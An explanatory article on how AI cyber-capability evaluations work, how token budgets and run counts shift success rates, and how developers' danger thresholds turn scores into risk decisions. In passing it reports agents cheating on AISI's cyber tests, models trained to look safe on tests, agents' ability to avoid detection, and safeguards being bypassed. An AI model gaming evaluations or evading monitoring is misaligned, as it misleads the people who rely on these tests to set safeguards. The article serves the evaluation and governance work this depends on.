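# Test budgets and danger thresholds: how measured cyber capability informs AI risk decisions

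## What does a dangerous-capability test for cyberattacks measure?

An AI model can look harmless in a hacking test when the tester allows it little computation, and dangerous when the tester allows it a lot. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time on a small allowance and perhaps 30% on a large one. Developers and governments use these tests to decide how tightly to guard a model, so the allowance can change their decision.

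A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a company's network, if somebody tried to make it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made an early and influential case for such tests. It proposed separate evaluations for what a model is able to do and what it is inclined to do. Its rule of thumb for ability is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its skills would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves on its own. The results should then inform decisions about whether to continue training the model, whether and how to release it, what to tell outsiders, and how well to protect it from theft.

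This makes the test different from an ordinary benchmark, even when the tasks are the same. A benchmark mostly serves to rank models, so if a poor set-up lowers a score, the ranking is misleading. In a dangerous-capability test, the same mistake can lead a developer to release a model with too little protection. The tester therefore has to look for the most that the model can do, and a failure means very little until someone has tried hard to produce a success. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step made it perform much better. They also want some tests to stay private, because a developer who trains a model on the test itself can make it look safe without making it safe. They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

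In early dangerous-capability tests, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread copies of themselves, and OpenAI tested GPT-4 on cybersecurity operations. In 2024, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Phuong and colleagues, tested Google's Gemini models on cybersecurity, persuasion and deception, self-proliferation, self-reasoning, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing agents.

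### One run, from instruction to end

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. The agent is a language model plus a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe a typical set-up in detail in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They developed it for benchmarks in software, mathematics and medicine, and also used cyber results that AISI had collected under a nearly identical procedure.

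The run starts with an instruction, such as to find a secret stored on a named server. The model writes some reasoning and a command. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated machine and returns the output, which the model reads before writing another command. The tools can be as simple as a command line and a Python interpreter, but in AISI's simulated networks the agent also has Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking software.

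All of this uses up tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The *token budget* is the maximum number of tokens the agent may read and write in one run. McFadyen and colleagues count all input and output, including the model's private reasoning.

When a scaffold sends the model the whole transcript every turn, the total number of tokens the model reads grows much faster than the transcript. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript is 100,000 tokens long after 50 turns, but the model has read about 2.5 million. For real runs on one software benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns come to as many as 16 million tokens, or 64,000 a turn, most of which must be re-reading.

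Eventually the transcript outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Older scaffolds had to stop there. Newer ones can use *context compaction*, in which the model summarizes its earlier work and the scaffold replaces the original turns with the summary. This lets the agent keep working far beyond its context window, but the summary may omit a detail that matters later. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiments, compaction happened whenever the transcript passed 130,000 tokens.

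A run can end when the agent submits the right answer or reaches the goal, or when the budget runs out. In some set-ups, the agent can also give up. McFadyen and colleagues made that hard to do. After each wrong submission, their scaffold prompted the model to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach, up to 999 times. To keep the model from repeating itself, they stopped the run if a second model judged three or more submissions in a row to be the same answer.

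The *success rate* is the share of runs that reach the goal at a stated budget. Testers need several runs per task because the same model on the same task will succeed on one occasion and fail on another. The AISI data that McFadyen and colleagues used cover 71 tasks with five runs each, which makes 355 runs per model. Five is still few. A model that solves a task once in five tries scores 20% on it, and its true rate could easily be 5% or 50%. (The average over all 71 tasks is steadier than that.)

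The result also depends on what counts as a success. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An automatic grader can confirm that the agent gave the right answer, but someone has to read the transcript to check whether it used the attack that the task was meant to test.

### Four kinds of test, and what each leaves out

The most common kind of test is the *capture-the-flag task*, a self-contained hacking exercise borrowed from competitions. The agent connects to a vulnerable server and has to recover a hidden string, the flag. Ghanem (2025) explained in a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, that testers like the format because grading only requires comparing two strings. AISI's tasks cover skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

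Ghanem acknowledged several weaknesses in capture-the-flag tasks. Players publish their solutions, so a model may have read the answer to any public task, and AISI therefore commissions its own. Scoring is all or nothing, which hides how close a failed run came. Most tasks use only Linux servers. The network is usually a handful of machines that can all reach one another, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout, and there are few false trails. Much of a real intrusion is dull searching, which designers leave out of games for human players. The tasks also rarely include good defensive monitoring, and Ghanem said an agent's ability to avoid getting caught would probably be the first thing to check.

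Exploit-writing benchmarks isolate one harder skill. An exploit is code that turns a flaw in a program into control over it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) surveys such benchmarks, including ExploitGym, in which the agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to build a working exploit from it. The 898 cases come from ordinary applications, V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser) and the core of Linux. These targets are much closer than a puzzle server to what an attacker would face. In the two best results in the survey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. Because the tester supplies the flaw, the score doesn't measure whether an agent can find one. It also doesn't measure whether the agent can get into an organisation or move around inside it.

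To test whether an agent can carry out an attack of many steps, testers build a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network. AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a corporate network with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The agent has to steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally extract data from a protected database. Testers score each run by the steps completed, so an unfinished run still shows how far the agent got. Irregular, a security company whose tests OpenAI and Anthropic use, has built multi-step scenarios modelled on real attacks. When it introduced them in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, Irregular wrote that no model it had tried could solve any of them. The company was describing its own product, and models have improved since.

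Ranges are the most realistic of the simulated tests, but they are still easier than real attacks. AISI's ranges begin with the agent already inside the network. In the spring of 2026 they had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and agents were not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Ghanem had wanted defensive tooling in the ranges more than a year earlier, and says it has been slow to arrive partly because the people who could build a convincing defended network are busy defending real ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, also calls for live defenders, but acknowledges that such tests cost far more and that their results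 depend on how good the defenders are.

The remaining option is to test the agent on software and systems that people really use, with no planted flaws. AISI has said it will track the results of AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities and of trial attacks on real systems. These tests are more realistic, but nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. The number of flaws found therefore can't be converted into a success rate, and a run that finds nothing may mean that the model is weak or that the program is sound. Finding a flaw in a program also falls far short of completing an attack on an organisation.

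Most of these tests run the agent without human help, although a criminal with some skill could nudge it whenever it got stuck. AISI's testers sometimes have an expert give the agent hints between steps. Ghanem described the result as qualitative information about how close the agent is to a solution, which is useful but hard to express as a success rate.

### Why testers set limits

An agent left alone could run almost indefinitely, so every test needs a stopping rule. Testers cap tokens, turns, time, money or the number of attempts, usually in combination. AISI uses caps to keep tests affordable and results comparable. Until late 2025, the caps also seemed to have little effect, because most models lost track of the task early and extra budget rarely changed the result.

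With a limit of 50 million tokens per run, AISI paid about $10 for the average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,500 per model, and the total rises with each additional model, set-up or repeat. Time can be a tighter constraint than money, because AISI often has access to a model only for a short period before release and has to finish its report before that period ends.

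When AISI tracks progress over the years, it limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that the results are comparable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this cap understates what the models can do. The cap is sensible for drawing a trend line but would be a poor choice for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. A reader who sees a result without its cap can't tell which purpose it was meant for.

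Published sources often don't state the test budget. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources for the benchmarks they studied, most of them outside cybersecurity, and 42 gave no token limit. Caps on turns and on cost were missing even more often. Where sources do state a limit, the units differ, and a cap of 250 turns is hard to compare with a cap of three hours without working out how many tokens each allows.

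The "number of attempts" can mean how many answers an agent may submit within one run or how many separate runs the tester starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that one long run gives the agent room to explore and repair its mistakes, while several short runs raise the chance that at least one goes well. The two approaches are poor substitutes for each other on long tasks. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who gave a model ten runs of 10 million tokens each would have used 100 million tokens and reported a success rate of zero.

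### With safeguards and without

A released model usually has *safeguards*: it refuses some requests, and separate programs called classifiers may block dangerous questions or answers. If the tester leaves these on, a failed run could mean either that the model couldn't carry out the attack or that it could but a safeguard stopped it. These two findings have very different implications for a decision about risk.

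Dangerous-capability tests therefore often run with the safeguards switched off. According to Siddik, OpenAI ran at least one evaluation meant to draw out a model's full cyber ability without the classifiers that protect the public product. Classifiers are easier to switch off than refusals, because they sit outside the model, while refusals are trained into it. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a test at the end of development may reveal little about the underlying model if the developer has already trained it for safety, so they recommend testing throughout development.

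The unprotected model's abilities matter even if the company never releases it in that form, because safeguards can fail. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, says that the institute found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested, although some took far more expert effort than others. Someone who stole a copy of the model could also run it without the external classifiers.

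Shevlane and colleagues ask for tests both with and without safeguards. Testing with safeguards shows what a user can get out of the product today, while testing without them shows what the developer is relying on them to hold back. Developers write danger thresholds to settle when stronger safeguards become due, so the score without safeguards is the one to compare with a threshold.

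## Where do the danger thresholds lie, and how does a test score bear on them?

The main developers' published cyber thresholds describe what a model could do for an attacker. They include no numerical cutoff for test scores, so people at each company have to judge whether a set of test results meets the description.

### The wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with fairly good patching and security controls), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

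A model is Critical if it meets either an exploit condition or an attack condition. To meet the exploit condition, it must use tools, without human help, to find zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't know about yet) and build working exploits for them, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". To meet the attack condition, it must devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

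Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. The 2025 text also commits OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what the safeguards should be.

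OpenAI restates the levels in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The upper two of the document's three cyber tiers closely follow High and Critical. OpenAI calls the tiers "measurable thresholds", but the published descriptions contain no measurements. The closest they come to a success rate is the middle tier's example of a model that "demonstrates consistency in operations", and OpenAI doesn't say how consistent the model would have to be.

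Google DeepMind has a single threshold for cyber. It builds its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) around "critical capability levels", each defined as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. In the September 2025 version, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a model reaches the cyber level if it gives enough "uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift here means how much more an attacker can do with the model's help than without generative AI. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower tier of warning levels for some other risks, but not for cyber.

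Anthropic has no cyber threshold, according to Anterola and colleagues (July 2026). Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned models that could greatly enhance or automate destructive cyberattacks, but left the exact threshold for later. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber capability, but no result would require stronger safeguards under the policy.

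None of this wording specifies a success rate, a number of attempts or a token budget. Most of the ambiguity comes from the word "can". Suppose that a model builds a working browser exploit in one run out of fifty, and that each run costs $200. Under OpenAI's text, one could say that the model can develop browser exploits, because a criminal could get one for $10,000 on average, or that it can't, because 98% of its runs fail.

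The companies give some guidance on how much effort testers should put into drawing out a model's capabilities. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything its assumed attacker could get out of the model, so it uses the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. Google DeepMind says it seeks to use "appropriate" scaffolding and inference compute. Both policies suggest a large test budget, but neither specifies its size.

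### From a score to a verdict

To connect a score to one of these descriptions, a developer first chooses proxy tasks, which are cheaper and safer to run than a real attack. Before testing, it decides what level of performance will count as a warning. Afterward, it has to argue that the results on the proxy tasks indicate whether the model fits the description.

At OpenAI, the proxies are automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold". The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. Otherwise it can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as having human experts try to get the model to attack something. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

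Google DeepMind has a similar arrangement. Its "early warning evaluations" have "alert thresholds", which a model should reach some time before the critical level. When a model reaches one, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level. If it isn't very close, the company may move the alert threshold. That's reasonable when the evaluation turns out to have been too easy a proxy. But it also means that the company can adjust the numerical threshold, while the binding critical level is still defined in words.

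A finding that a model is below the threshold matters a great deal. Google DeepMind considers a model's risk acceptable if it reaches none of the company's levels, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. Outsiders can rarely check such a finding because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, companies often rely on their own private tests.

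### Ruling a threshold in and ruling it out

The argument that a model is below a danger threshold is roughly that a model with the dangerous ability would have reached a certain score on a set of tasks, and this one didn't. This works only if any dangerous model would pass those tasks, so fairly easy tasks are a good choice. For example, a model that can't solve beginners' hacking puzzles probably can't break into a bank.

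Showing that a model has reached a threshold requires tasks that only a dangerous model would pass, so easy tasks are useless for this. A model could solve every capture-the-flag task in a collection and still make no progress attacking a company with a competent security team. OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that the model has reached it.

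The test budget matters more for arguing that a model hasn't reached a danger threshold than for arguing that it has. If an agent breaks into a hardened system using 10 million tokens, there is no need to test whether it could do so with 100 million. If it fails, the tester learns something about budgets up to 10 million tokens but not much about larger ones. So ruling a threshold out requires evidence about the model's capability ceiling, which is the most it can achieve for a given kind of user with a given budget, tools and skill.

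OpenAI regards any one-time attempt at elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability) as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because elicitation techniques keep improving. This is right, but it's awkward for a company that wants to show a model is safe, since knowing that a model can do at least this much doesn't rule out that it can do more. OpenAI has dealt with this partly by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

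Small samples make it harder still to rule out a capability, even at a fixed budget. In a table of results on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5% because it completed none of ten runs. Ten failures don't support that figure, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail ten times in a row about one time in nine. To exclude a rate of 5% with 95% confidence, a tester would need 59 failures in a row. At that test's 100 million tokens per run, this would take 5.9 billion tokens, and the result would still hold only for that budget and scaffold.

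One reproducible success can outweigh any number of failures elsewhere if it is genuine and its target resembles those in the threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. By September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level, citing in *Path to Astra* (2026) working exploits that the model had built against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The exploits alone didn't settle the matter, because someone still had to decide that these targets stood for "many" critical systems.

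### Measuring expected harm instead

Some researchers think capability is the wrong basis for thresholds. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that capability is only a source of risk, and that the amount of harm also depends on who the attackers are, whom they attack and what has to go right for an attack to succeed. They propose estimating the harm itself, with a method they developed mainly on cyberattacks.

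The method begins with a set of scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a way in. For each scenario, the modellers estimate four quantities, and multiply them:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the probabilities that each step of the attack works, given that the previous steps worked. An attacker has to get in, then run malicious code, then move to other machines, and so on. The modellers calculate the chance of success first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then for attackers who have the model. The difference between the two results is the model's uplift.

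Suppose 100 gangs each attempt 20 attacks a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million in damage per success. The annual harm is $100 million. A model that doubles their success rate raises it to $200 million. If the model also saves them enough labour to attempt twice as many attacks, the harm reaches $400 million. A capability test would measure only the change in the success rate.

Benchmarks serve as "key risk indicators". Experts look at a model's benchmark results and estimate how far a model of that ability would shift each quantity in the formula. Murray and colleagues use a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, discuss them and then revise them. Each estimate is a most likely value with a range around it. A computer then draws values from those ranges many times, which gives a distribution of possible harm instead of a single figure. The aim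 is to be able to say, for example, that if a model scores above X on this benchmark, we can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. A regulator could compare that with a limit, as the US aviation authority does when it requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

Anterola and colleagues applied the same approach to Claude Mythos Preview. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) and calculated that public access to a model of that ability would add about $68 billion. Roughly $50 billion of this would come from low-skill crime such as phishing and business email fraud, and $18 billion from more capable attackers. To keep the additional harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access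 would allow.

The experts' judgement is the least reliable part of these numbers. Murray and colleagues say they depend on it because there is very little data on harm that AI has actually caused, so they can't check most of the estimates against events. They also found so few people who understand both AI and a given field of risk that they're exploring the use of language models as additional estimators.

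Multiplying the probabilities of the steps compounds errors in the experts' estimates. If they give each step of a seven-step attack a 70% chance of working, the whole attack has an 8% chance of success, but at 80% per step it has a 21% chance. Few people could confidently say whether an unmeasured step has a 70% or an 80% chance of working, yet the difference changes the expected harm by a factor of two and a half.

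Something similar appears in the calculation for Mythos Preview. For capable criminal groups, Anterola and colleagues applied step probabilities from an earlier study of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business to the takeover of a corporate network. Multiplying these probabilities gives a success rate of about 8%. The model completed six out of ten runs on The Last Ones, but that range had no active defenders, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. The headline total still uses the evidence from the range for this group of attackers, and nobody knows how much to discount it for the missing defenders.

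Many of the other inputs are also guesses, as Anterola and colleagues say. They adjusted the baseline for each type of attack to make the total $500 billion, they have no source for the figures on how much each form of release exposes, and they set the defensive benefits of AI to zero. They therefore make only one strong claim, that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm across the range of estimates for total cybercrime.

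That claim is probably true, but mostly because the bar is so low. A billion dollars is 0.2% of $500 billion. Almost any tool that criminals find useful would clear it, so clearing it says little about whether a model is unusually dangerous. (The billion-dollar figure also comes from a Californian law in which it refers to a single incident, and Anterola and colleagues use it only as a rough reference point for annual totals.)

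Murray and colleagues make the good reply that qualitative assessments also rest on expert judgement, only less visibly. If a company writes that a model "significantly" increases risk, no later event can prove it wrong, whereas if a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't appear, somebody can go back and find the bad estimate. The method also shows which step of an attack matters most, and therefore which test is worth paying for. These are strong reasons to build such models, but not yet to use the dollar figure to decide when safeguards become due.

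### Too vague, and too different to compare

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, objects that the High cyber threshold sounds vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also notes that High requires the model to *automate* things, though a model could make human hackers far more effective well before it automated their work. The commentary doesn't treat this gap as especially alarming, because small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse.

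Companies can find the wording of their own thresholds hard to apply. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues quote its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, where the company acknowledges that for the lower threshold "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold".

The developers give reasons for relying on judgement. Google DeepMind writes that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments will often be partly subjective. OpenAI wants to weigh all the available evidence, including how sound each test was, and a fixed cut-off would leave no room for that. Tests also go out of date quickly, which may be the best argument for words. Models now score about 93% on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, and Anterola and colleagues reject it as an indicator for that reason. A threshold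 tied to a Cybench score would no longer separate one leading model from another, whereas OpenAI could still apply its wording of April 2025 to Astra more than sixteen months later. (That wording may not last much longer, because OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.)

This is a good argument against writing benchmark scores into a policy, but a much weaker one against writing in a budget. A company could define "can" as "can, for a criminal group willing to spend $50,000", and it would not have to revise that definition when new benchmarks came out. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an emerging consensus among the Forum's member companies on core cyber thresholds. The Forum also advises companies to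 write detailed threat scenarios that name the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely impact. Adding the attacker's budget to that list would be a small change.

Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's cyber level describe roughly the same harm, but that neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. Even where the levels overlap, OpenAI defines its threshold by what the model can do and Google DeepMind by how much harm would follow, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's.

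Two models released in April 2026 show the practical effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, and OpenAI classified it as High and introduced the safeguards for that level. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still choose to protect the model, but it had not committed to doing so at any particular level of cyber capability.

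Anterola and colleagues want a minimum standard for every company. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if it completed The Last Ones at a rate distinguishably above zero, with 100 million tokens per run, a fixed scaffold and a preset number of runs. Both April models would have triggered these safeguards. Harder tests would define higher levels.

The proposal is far easier to audit than any of the existing thresholds, but its statistical rule doesn't prevent a reaction to a single lucky run, as it was meant to. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, that happens as soon as the model succeeds once, whether in ten runs or in a thousand. If they had required the lower end to be above 5%, GPT-5.5's two successes in ten would not have been enough.

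Reacting to one completion is defensible, since a single genuine success is good evidence that a model can do the task. But the chance of triggering the rule then depends heavily on the number of runs, which Anterola and colleagues don't specify. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty.

The standard would also apply later than OpenAI's own rules did. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and neither of that month's models in Anterola and colleagues' table completed a run. The delay may be acceptable if the standard serves as a minimum for companies with weaker rules.

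The token limit is harder to defend as a measure of danger. Anterola and colleagues set it at 100 million so that every company faces the same test, and they acknowledge that a model with no completions at that budget might achieve one with a larger budget. An attacker has no reason to stop at 100 million tokens. How much the standard would miss depends on how steeply success rises with a larger budget.

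## How much does success rise when an agent may spend more?

In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget has added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For most models, the success rate was still rising at the largest budget AISI tried. Larger budgets help far less on some other kinds of task. On one medical benchmark, a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference.

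Testers can show how an agent's success rate changes with its budget by drawing a *capability curve*. Most published results give only a *point estimate*, the success rate at a single budget. A point estimate doesn't show whether the agent would succeed more often with a larger budget.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published a joint study of larger budgets. Each ran some of its private cyber tasks on frontier models released through November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used context compaction or a similar technique.

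Both older and newer models did better with larger token budgets, but the newer ones gained more. AISI and Irregular concluded that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluations in the field typically allowed. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. If that share refers to AISI's 71-task collection, it comes to about six tasks that a test capped at 10 million tokens would have recorded as beyond the models. The long runs were still fairly cheap. Irregular paid less than $1 on average for a run at its easier challenges and up to $20 for most of the hard ones, although a few came close to $100.

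AISI notes that its study covered only cyber tasks and that it couldn't determine exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. It used the same type of scaffold throughout, though, so the difference between older and newer models probably comes from the models. AISI also notes that it did enough runs to show that success rises with budget, but too few to establish the true success rates, so the curves and their flat stretches could shift with more runs. This last caveat matters most for a decision about thresholds, because there is good evidence that more tokens help, but much weaker evidence that a particular model reaches a particular success rate at 50 million tokens.

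By May 2026 the newest models were too good at these tasks for the collection to show much effect from a larger budget. With only 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in every run, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every run. When AISI removed the token cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time. Success can't rise further once a model solves every task, so testers need harder tests to measure how budget affects the strongest models.

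### A worked example

AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used. In other words, every doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points:

success at the larger budget = success at the smaller budget + gain per doubling × number of doublings

To illustrate how far a score might move with a larger token budget, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. These figures are not measurements of any named model.

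Fifty million is 25 times two million, or 4.64 doublings. The success rate rises by 25 points over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points.

| Token budget | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% |
| 4 million | 10% |
| 8 million | 16% |
| 16 million | 21% |
| 32 million | 27% |
| 50 million | 30% |

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds at least 20% of the time. (No real policy contains this threshold.) The model starts at 5%, so it must gain 15 points. That takes 2.79 doublings of the budget, or 6.9 times the original, which is just under 14 million tokens. A tester who allows 10 million tokens will measure about 17.5% and clear the model, while one who allows 20 million will measure about 23% for the same model and call for safeguards.

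The crossing point is also sensitive to small measurement errors. If the true rate at 50 million tokens were 35%, the model would cross the line at 10 million tokens, and if it were 25%, at about 22 million. An error of five points in either direction, which is easy to make with a few dozen runs, moves the crossing point by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6.

Each equal gain in success takes more tokens than the last. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens and the one from 25 million to 50 million takes 25 million, yet each raises success by the same 5.4 points. The straight line can't hold at every budget, because it would reach zero at about 1 million tokens and 100% only at about 400 billion. It describes the middle of a curve and may not hold at the ends.

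### Attacks of many steps

A larger budget can help more in a network attack, because an agent can get stuck at any of a long chain of steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges. The Last Ones is the corporate network with a 32-step attack, and Cooling Tower has a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery.

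Progress again rose with the logarithm of the budget, and AISI saw no *plateau*, a stretch where more budget no longer raises success noticeably. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%. This probably means 59% more steps completed, not a rise of 59 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, and 59% more would be 15.6. In April 2026 AISI reported that the same model averaged 16 steps with up to 100 million tokens, a gain of just under 20 percentage points.

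Newer models also got further on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later. With ten times as many tokens, Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps. If models improved at an even pace, the larger budget added roughly as many steps as a year of model development. Letting an agent run for longer takes no particular technical sophistication and little money, since McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for these runs.

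None of the seven models finished The Last Ones. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack. The run therefore covered 69% of the steps but only 43% of the estimated work, so counting steps overstates how close an agent is to success when it stalls late in the attack.

AISI's posts from April 2026 onward estimate 20 hours for the whole attack, up from its earlier estimate of 14, without explaining the change. AISI may have revised the cyber range or changed how it counts the time. The later estimate is the better one to use for the range as a whole, but the best run's "6 of 14 hours" can't be restated as "6 of 20", because nobody outside AISI knows which steps account for the extra time.

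Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. With up to 100 million tokens, it succeeded in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps over all ten, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. It didn't complete Cooling Tower, but AISI cautioned that this didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the equipment.

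In May AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. This version completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs according to the same post, although Anterola and colleagues list two. Having two versions of Mythos Preview confused public discussion of the model. The research organisation Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and that the April version, which Anthropic gave to its partners, was much stronger.

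These comparisons are rough because each model had only ten runs. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and six in ten are consistent with a rate between about 26% and 88%. Two equally capable models would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower completions make it more likely that the improvement is real, because the earlier version had none.

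AISI often has even fewer runs at the largest budgets, which matter most to anyone who wants to rule a capability out. It ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fifteen times each with up to 10 million tokens, but only five times each with up to 100 million. It never gave the two oldest models in its chart more than 10 million.

A model can now get through much better security on a budget of this size. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that the two models had solved a harder range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

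### When does a curve count as flat?

McFadyen and colleagues defined a curve exactly so that they could compare curves across subjects, and they applied the definition to seven benchmarks. Two were AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens per run, and The Last Ones, with a cap of 100 million. The other five were TerminalBench (jobs at a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software), FrontierMath (expert mathematics), HealthBench (clinical questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). These had caps of between 5 million and 30 million tokens, and each of six models made ten runs per task, five with feedback on its answers and five without.

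For each run i, let s_i be the final score, which on most benchmarks is 1 for a solved task and 0 for an unsolved one. Let κ_i be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. Then:

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The capability curve S(t) is the average of S_i(t) over all runs. Suppose an agent attempts a task five times, solving it after 3 million, 8 million and 40 million tokens in three runs and failing in the other two. S(t) is then zero below 3 million tokens, 20% from 3 million to 8 million, 40% from 8 million to 40 million, and 60% above that. A single set of long runs also gives the success rate at every smaller budget, provided that an agent with a smaller budget would have behaved the same way up to the cut-off.

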